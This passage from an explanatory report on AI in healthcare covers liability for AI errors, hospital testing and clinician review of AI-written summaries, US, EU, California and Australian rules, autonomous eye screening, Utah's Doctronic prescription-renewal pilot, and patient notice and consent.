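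The revised directive allows EU countries to use compensation schemes, preferably not publicly funded, for people harmed by defective products when no liable party exists or can pay. These schemes could help patients harmed by a bankrupt start-up's product, but they aren't a general no-fault system.

Strict hospital liability would make the hospital pay for harm from AI-assisted care whether or not anyone there was negligent. The hospital would then recover money from the developer if the software was defective. This approach is probably the most practical of the three for AI that hospitals choose. The patient has one obvious party to claim against, the one the Dutch patients named most often. A hospital can also test the software, count its errors, stop using it and buy insurance, none of which an individual radiologist can easily do.

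Hospitals can't retrain a faulty model, though, and small ones might avoid useful AI because they couldn't afford the risk. Strict liability for AI alone could also give hospitals a financial reason to stick with worse care. In a made-up example, radiologists miss 8 of every 100 tumours alone and 6 with AI. A hospital that had to pay for all 6 misses with AI, but only for the negligent ones among the 8 without it, might save money by not using AI. Applying the same rule to care with and without AI would remove this incentive, but it would cost more and change malpractice law far beyond AI.

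Hospital liability also wouldn't help someone who followed a chatbot's bad advice at home, who would have to claim against the developer.

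## What should hospitals and regulators do to earn patients' trust?

Hospitals can earn trust in their AI by testing it on their own patients, measuring whether clinicians' reviews catch its mistakes, and publishing the results. This work is expensive, and most current rules don't require it. The rules usually make a clinician responsible for the AI's output without ensuring that the clinician has the time and information to check it.

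### A hospital introduces AI-written summaries

Suppose a hospital plans to use software to write summaries like Camila's after 1,000 visits a week. (Numbers in this example are made up unless a source is named.) American hospitals can start from *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) released in September 2025. The Joint Commission is the main accreditor of American hospitals, and CHAI brings together health systems, companies and patient groups. The guidance covers testing, monitoring, informing patients and reporting errors, but leaves most of the details to each hospital.

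The hospital should first test the software on its own consultations, because its patients may have accents, interpreters or illnesses that were rare in the developer's tests. Two clinicians could each compare the same 300 summaries with recordings of the visits. At 15 minutes per summary, this would take them 150 hours in total. If they found serious errors in six summaries (2%), the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 4%. Estimates for small groups would be even less certain. If 30 of the patients had used an interpreter and none of their summaries contained a serious error, the true rate for such patients could still be nearly 10%.

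Many hospitals use AI without testing it on their own data. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) cites research in which 61% of hospitals that used AI had tested its accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested it for bias. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and small hospitals are more likely to buy standard products and trust the vendor's assurances.

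Before anyone sees the test results, the hospital should set the minimum accuracy it will accept from the tool. Otherwise, managers who have already paid for the software may accept whatever score it gets. A reasonable minimum is that the software makes no more serious errors than the hospital's own clinicians do when they write summaries, with a stricter limit for medicines and doses. Some patients may then get no summary at all, although 68.4% of respondents in the survey by Zhou and colleagues preferred an AI's summary to none. But a patient who takes the wrong dose because of a summary would have been better off without one.

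Most patients want a doctor to review every summary. If the hospital's doctors can spare 20 hours a week for this, they can spend 72 seconds on each of the 1,000 summaries or four minutes on each of the 300 riskiest. Concentrating on the riskiest is probably safer, if the hospital can identify them. It can't do so from the summaries alone, because a summary that leaves out a change of medicine looks just like the summary of a visit where nothing changed. The prescribing system separately records what the doctor ordered, so the hospital could require a review whenever that record shows a new or altered prescription. It would also need to check a random sample of the other summaries to find out whether this sorting works.

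The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend more frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions than for tools that only help with documentation. Visit summaries are documentation, but patients act on them at home, so the hospital should monitor the software that produces them as closely as it would a clinical tool.

Hospitals should state on each summary that software wrote it and whether a clinician has checked it. The label "AI-assisted" is too vague if 700 patients a week receive unreviewed text, because many of them will assume that their doctor read it. A hospital will probably lose some goodwill by labelling summaries honestly. Patients at Duke were slightly less satisfied with messages labelled as AI-written, and patients might be more bothered to learn that nobody checked the text.

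The hospital also has to decide who answers for errors. A doctor can answer for a summary she approved, but not for the choice of software or for a timetable that gave her 72 seconds to read it. A named senior manager should answer for those. Under the 2025 guidance, hospitals should designate someone to lead their use of AI and should keep the governing board informed. This helps only if that person has the authority to switch the software off, which may meet opposition from colleagues who have come to depend on the time it saves.

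Patients can notice errors that an audit would miss, because they were at the visit and know what happened afterwards. They need a simple way to report these errors and someone with time to answer. The people Stein and colleagues interviewed worried that wrong information would stay in their medical records permanently, so a correction should change the record as well as the summary.

Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that when an error could have caused harm, hospitals report it confidentially to an independent organisation, which can warn others. In August 2026, ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Confidentiality encourages hospitals to report, but it also keeps patients from learning how their own hospital is doing.

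To earn patients' trust, the hospital would have to publish its results, including how many summaries it checked and how many contained serious errors before and after review. This can make honest hospitals look worse, because one that checks 500 summaries and finds ten errors may seem more dangerous than one that checks 20 and finds none. Lawyers for injured patients will also read the figures. Regulators could make publication fairer by requiring every hospital to count errors in the same way.

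### What a certificate can show

American hospitals can now get outside recognition for this kind of work. In May 2026, CHAI (2026) released playbooks that turn the earlier guidance into specific controls in eight areas, including risk assessment and the management of outside suppliers. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification the following week, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. In August, Hughes (2026) reported in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* that the New Jersey network, where Stein and colleagues did their interviews, had become the first health system to earn it. In December, the American College of Radiology announced a similar programme for radiology departments, which will start with ten pilot sites in 2027, according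 to Jeffries (2026) in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*.

The Joint Commission certifies hospitals, not AI products. Its certificate shows that a hospital has people and procedures for overseeing AI, but a patient could easily take it to mean that the AI reading her scan is accurate. In the experiment by Bracic and colleagues, national certification of the AI itself swayed people. A certificate for the hospital may reassure patients just as much, even though they learn less from it about the tool.

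Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of hospitals should each test the same products. Hospitals don't test every new doctor's basic competence because state licensing agencies have already checked it, but no agency does this for AI. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories to test AI products. The Biden administration favoured that approach, while the Trump administration opposes it, partly over concerns that a coalition with many industry members could entrench the biggest vendors.

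Some central testing seems necessary if small hospitals are to use AI safely. A laboratory with 50,000 recorded visits could measure rare errors and differences between groups of patients far better than a hospital with 300. The hospital would still have to check that the product works with its own microphones, record system and patients, but that test could be much smaller.

### Do the rules secure real review?

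A hospital that skipped most of these steps for its visit summaries would break few laws written for AI. The table shows how the rules in four places apply to software that only summarizes what people said at a visit.

| Place | Must a regulator clear the software first? | Must a clinician check each summary? | Must the hospital tell the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Usually not | Not under the AI Act | Not under the AI Act |
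| United States (federal rules) | Usually not | No | No |
| California | No separate state clearance | No | Yes, unless a licensed provider has reviewed it |
| Australia | No | Yes, as a professional duty | Yes, because recording the visit requires consent |

The EU's AI Act places its most demanding requirements for human oversight on "high-risk" systems. Hekler and Buettner note that these include most healthcare AI for triage, diagnosis and treatment. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Under Article 26, hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Developers must also tell hospitals how well a system performs on particular groups of patients.

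Most of these duties don't apply yet. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone them from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in medical devices, and from August 2026 to December 2027 for other high-risk uses, such as ranking emergency patients by urgency. The European Commission has also proposed changing medical device law to remove devices from the Act's direct requirements. The Act's duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to make a decision about them covers emergency triage, but not a medical device that reads scans.

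If the oversight rules take effect, they will address several things that reviewers need, including the authority to reject the AI's output. But a hospital could still appoint a well-trained radiologist, give her more scans than she can review properly, and argue that it had complied.

American law takes nearly the opposite approach. It exempts some decision-support software from FDA review if, among other conditions, the software doesn't analyse medical images and clinicians can examine the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on it. In January 2026 the FDA said it would also refrain from regulating some tools that give a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The possibility of a clinician's review thus replaces the regulator's review, but nobody has to show that clinicians check the recommendations. This is a weak safeguard, given how often doctors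 in experiments accepted wrong advice.

The FDA concentrates its enforcement on AI that works without a physician, and Palmieri and colleagues think it would need a much larger budget to cover everything else. Even the AI devices it reviews often reach the market on limited evidence. According to Hekler and Buettner, about 97% of them got clearance because they were similar to an existing device, and developers had tested only 22 of 521 in randomised trials. Patients who find FDA approval reassuring may assume that it involves more testing than it does. The agency is still working out how to regulate devices that use generative AI, and the American Hospital Association sent it advice in October (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026).

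Under California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, a clinic that uses generative AI to write a message about a patient's health must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human provider. The clinic can leave out the notice if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. This exception is reasonable when a doctor has checked the message carefully, since the message is then effectively her own. But the law doesn't specify how careful the review must be, so a provider can click "approve" after barely reading the message, and the patient gets neither a careful review nor the warning that might have made them cautious.

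California could fix this by requiring the notice in every case, with wording that depends on what the clinician did. Duke's patients most liked the disclosure that named the doctor and mentioned automated tools, so such a notice needn't put people off.

Australia relies mainly on clinicians' professional duties. Under the Therapeutic Goods Administration's (TGA's) rules, most ordinary AI scribes don't count as medical devices, so responsibility for them falls to the clinicians who use them. Ahpra, the national agency that regulates health practitioners, tells practitioners that they remain responsible for safe care whatever technology they use. They must apply their own judgement to an AI's output, even if the TGA has approved the tool. They should also tell patients about their use of AI.

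This gives Australian doctors a strong personal reason to check, because they could face disciplinary action if they don't. It has much less influence on the hospital managers who choose the software and decide how many patients each doctor sees. Ahpra also usually learns about careless review from complaints, and patients can't complain about omissions they don't know about.

None of these rules requires hospitals to measure how many of the AI's errors their reviewers catch. A regulator could require this wherever a developer or hospital relies on clinician review to show that a tool is safe. The measurement would cost money, because someone has to establish the right answer for a sample of cases, but it would distinguish a reviewer who catches most errors from one who approves everything.

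### Eye screening without a clinician

Autonomous clinical AI is harder to evaluate because there is no reviewer whose performance can be measured. The most established example is screening for diabetic eye disease, where IDx-DR was followed by other FDA-cleared autonomous systems, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS.

Screening for diabetic eye disease is a relatively safe task to automate, for several reasons. IDx-DR answers one narrow question, whether the patient should see an eye specialist, and researchers tested it prospectively at several sites before the FDA authorised it. A patient with a positive result goes to a specialist, who can correct a false alarm. Missed disease is more serious, but diabetic patients are screened regularly, so a later test may find it. The company behind IDx-DR has also said it accepts liability for the system's diagnostic errors.

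Even here, good results in a trial don't guarantee that a system will work in ordinary clinics. Hekler and Buettner describe a similar Google system that was highly accurate in testing but ran into poor images, unreliable internet connections and workflow problems when clinics began to use it.

### Repeat prescriptions in Utah

Utah's experiment with automated prescription renewals began in January 2026 with much weaker evidence. The state's "regulatory sandbox" lets officials waive certain laws so that companies can try new technology, and under it an AI chatbot called Doctronic can renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, explains that the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about the patient's medical history. It then renews the prescription or transfers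 the patient to a doctor who works for the company.

Doctronic's AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines, and each renewal costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). It can't start new medicines, change treatments or renew controlled drugs. Doctronic's doctors are supposed to review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the AI works alone unless its own rules require it to call a clinician.

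These numbers are too small to rule out rare but serious errors. If doctors reviewed 250 renewals and found no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. If they found none in all 1,250, it could still be as high as about 0.24%, or one in 400. Some harms also appear too late for such a review to find. For example, a patient on blood thinners who has developed a stomach ulcer might bleed weeks after the renewal.

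As far as the public record shows, none of the evidence from before the launch was about renewals. Deseret News (2026) reported the company's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. Perrone found only one publication about the technology, a study by the company's own scientists in which the AI's diagnoses matched doctors' diagnoses in 80% of 500 online consultations.

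About three months into the pilot, every renewal still needed a practitioner's authorisation, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). The office had no robust evidence of benefits, though people had mentioned round-the-clock availability and help in several languages. In the first data that Utah released, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician (ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*).

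The newest figures cover January to September. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained them, and the radio station KUER published them in October. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. Reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both physicians disagreed with the AI. The company puts the AI's agreement with human doctors at 97% and reports no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now helping the state check the results.

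High agreement would be good evidence if the doctors had more information than the AI. In a JAMA Internal Medicine article, which Nonalgorithmic summarises, Jaiswal and colleagues point out that public documents don't show that the system has access to patients' laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for thyroid disease, are safe only with regular blood tests. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. If the reviewing doctors had only the same information as the AI, both could approve the same unsafe renewal, and the case would count as agreement.

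The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the pilot should require access to patients' health records, and compares this with the information clinicians usually have when renewing prescriptions. The comparison is fair, since a busy doctor may approve a renewal without opening the record. But a patient's own doctor can open it, and may remember that the last blood test was worrying.

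The way Utah set up the pilot also makes it harder to trust. Perrone reports that the state's medical licensing board learned of it from the news. In March, 11 board members asked the state to halt it, but officials kept it running. Patients who look to a medical institution to vouch for the AI would find that the most relevant one wanted to stop it. Five AI specialists oversee the programme, and none of them is a doctor. The state removed several medicines from the list in response to some concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats, and the head of its AI office thinks the system has been too cautious so far.

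It is also unclear who would be held responsible for a bad renewal. Jaiswal and colleagues found that the company's terms deny any doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration of disputes. The company has malpractice insurance, and its agreement with the state preserves patients' legal remedies, but the terms could make those remedies hard to use.

The FDA has not authorised any AI chatbot, and Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had sought the agency's permission. They regard their system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have proposed licensing AI medical services. Other states may therefore copy Utah before anyone knows how well its pilot worked.

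### When there aren't enough clinicians

The best argument for autonomous AI is that many patients can't see a clinician soon, or at all. Medical Economics (2026) cites a projection that the United States will be short by up to 86,000 physicians by 2036, and a survey in which new patients in big cities waited about 26 days for an appointment. A law that required a clinician to review every output could leave some of these patients with no care, while those who already have a doctor would lose little.

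Eye screening provides the clearest evidence that autonomous AI can improve access. In 2024, Wolf and colleagues published a randomised trial with 164 young Americans with diabetes. Everyone offered an AI eye exam during a diabetes clinic visit completed it, while 22% of those referred to an eye specialist completed an exam.

A less accurate test can find more disease if more people take it. In a made-up example, 100 of 1,000 people with diabetes have eye disease. If only 30% of the 1,000 see a specialist, who detects 95% of cases, about 28 people learn they have eye disease. If 90% have an AI exam with the accuracy of IDx-DR in its main trial, about 78 do. The AI would also refer about 75 healthy people, so the specialist would see about 150 people instead of 300.

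But those 78 people still need treatment. If only 40% of the people the AI refers can get to a specialist, about 31 of the 78 receive care, hardly more than before. Automating the first step does little good if the shortage is worse at the next one. Repeat prescriptions are also a harder case than screening, because a screening test can bring people into care, while an automatic renewal may replace the visit at which a doctor would have noticed a change. The renewal is still probably better than nothing for someone who would otherwise run out of blood-pressure tablets. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable American deaths a year, though easier renewals can't help people who have their tablets and don't take them.

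Critics also worry that if rich areas keep their doctors and poor areas get software, the patients with the most reason to distrust institutions will have the least human oversight. Governments might then feel less pressure to train and pay clinicians for poor areas. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 79.6% of respondents agreed that AI could make services more accessible in rural or remote places, but only 17 of the 275 lived in a rural area, so most were judging AI for places where they did not live.

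Requiring a clinician everywhere seems too strict, but a shortage of clinicians doesn't seem enough to justify autonomous AI, because it doesn't make a bad tool safe. Regulators should compare the AI with the care patients would actually get without it, and ask for evidence from similar patients before launch. They should also require that patients can reach a human quickly when the AI refers them or when they think it is wrong. Eye screening can meet these conditions where specialists can take the referrals. Utah's pilot might eventually meet them, but it began before anyone had shown that it met them.

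### Notice or consent?

Patients dealing with an autonomous system clearly have an interest in knowing that no clinician is involved. It is harder to decide what hospitals should tell patients about the dozens of other AI tools they use, and when patients should be able to refuse them. The 2025 guidance recommends notice "when appropriate" and consent "where and when relevant", but Palmieri and colleagues point out that this wording doesn't answer the hard questions. Doctors don't ask permission for each instrument they use, and a disclaimer on every radiology report might mean little to patients.

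Stein and colleagues propose three levels, depending on the risk:

| Level | What happens | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The hospital gives written notice, and the patient doesn't have to do anything | Reliable, low-risk tools, which they think are the majority |
| Assent | The hospital tells the patient about the AI and uses it only if the patient agrees | Medium-risk tools, such as AI scribes |
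| Informed consent | A clinician discusses risks, benefits and alternatives before the patient decides | High-risk tools, including autonomous ones |

They place scribes in the middle because a recording can expose private information and a mistake in the notes can affect later care. A patient who refuses a scribe faces no extra medical risk, since the doctor can write the notes instead. They think the decision to refuse a therapy chatbot that has improved treatment for depression calls for a full discussion, even if the chatbot poses only a medium risk, because refusing it might leave the patient worse off. They think requiring consent for every tool is neither justified nor feasible.

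This is a sensible compromise between telling patients nothing and asking them to sign a form for every algorithm. Stein and colleagues would require consent for tools that are highly prone to automation bias, because a clinician who approves nearly everything provides little oversight. A hospital therefore can't choose the right level until it has measured how well its clinicians review the tool's output.

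Their view that doctors needn't tell patients when they disagree with an AI is more doubtful. They argue that patients have already left the final judgement to the doctor, who weighs conflicting tests all the time without listing them. But the Norwegian patient Alexander's worry about a wrongly dismissed warning suggests that some patients would want to know. A doctor who overrules an alarm about cancer could at least record the reason and offer to explain it.

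Consent also protects patients less when they feel unable to refuse. The patient who wrote to NPR agreed to an AI scribe in the consulting room and felt uneasy about it afterwards. A hospital could ask for consent before the appointment, when saying no is easier. If it can't read a scan without AI, it should tell patients so instead of offering them a choice they don't have.

In 2025, the bioethicist Kayte Spector-Bagdady and the philosopher Alex John London raised a more basic objection, that disclosure can shift responsibility to patients. A hospital that warns patients about AI errors may believe it has done its duty, and may later argue that they accepted the risk. Yet patients can't test the software and often have no alternative, while the hospital could have tested it, limited its use or chosen a better product.

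The objection is strongest when a notice only warns. If the notice reads "AI may make mistakes, so check important information", Camila can do only part of the checking. She can spot a misspelled name, but she may not know that the doctor meant to stop one of her grandmother's tablets. The objection is much weaker when the notice includes useful information, such as the fact that no clinician has read the summary and a number to call about medicines. The hospital should also state that it remains responsible for the summary even if she misses a mistake.
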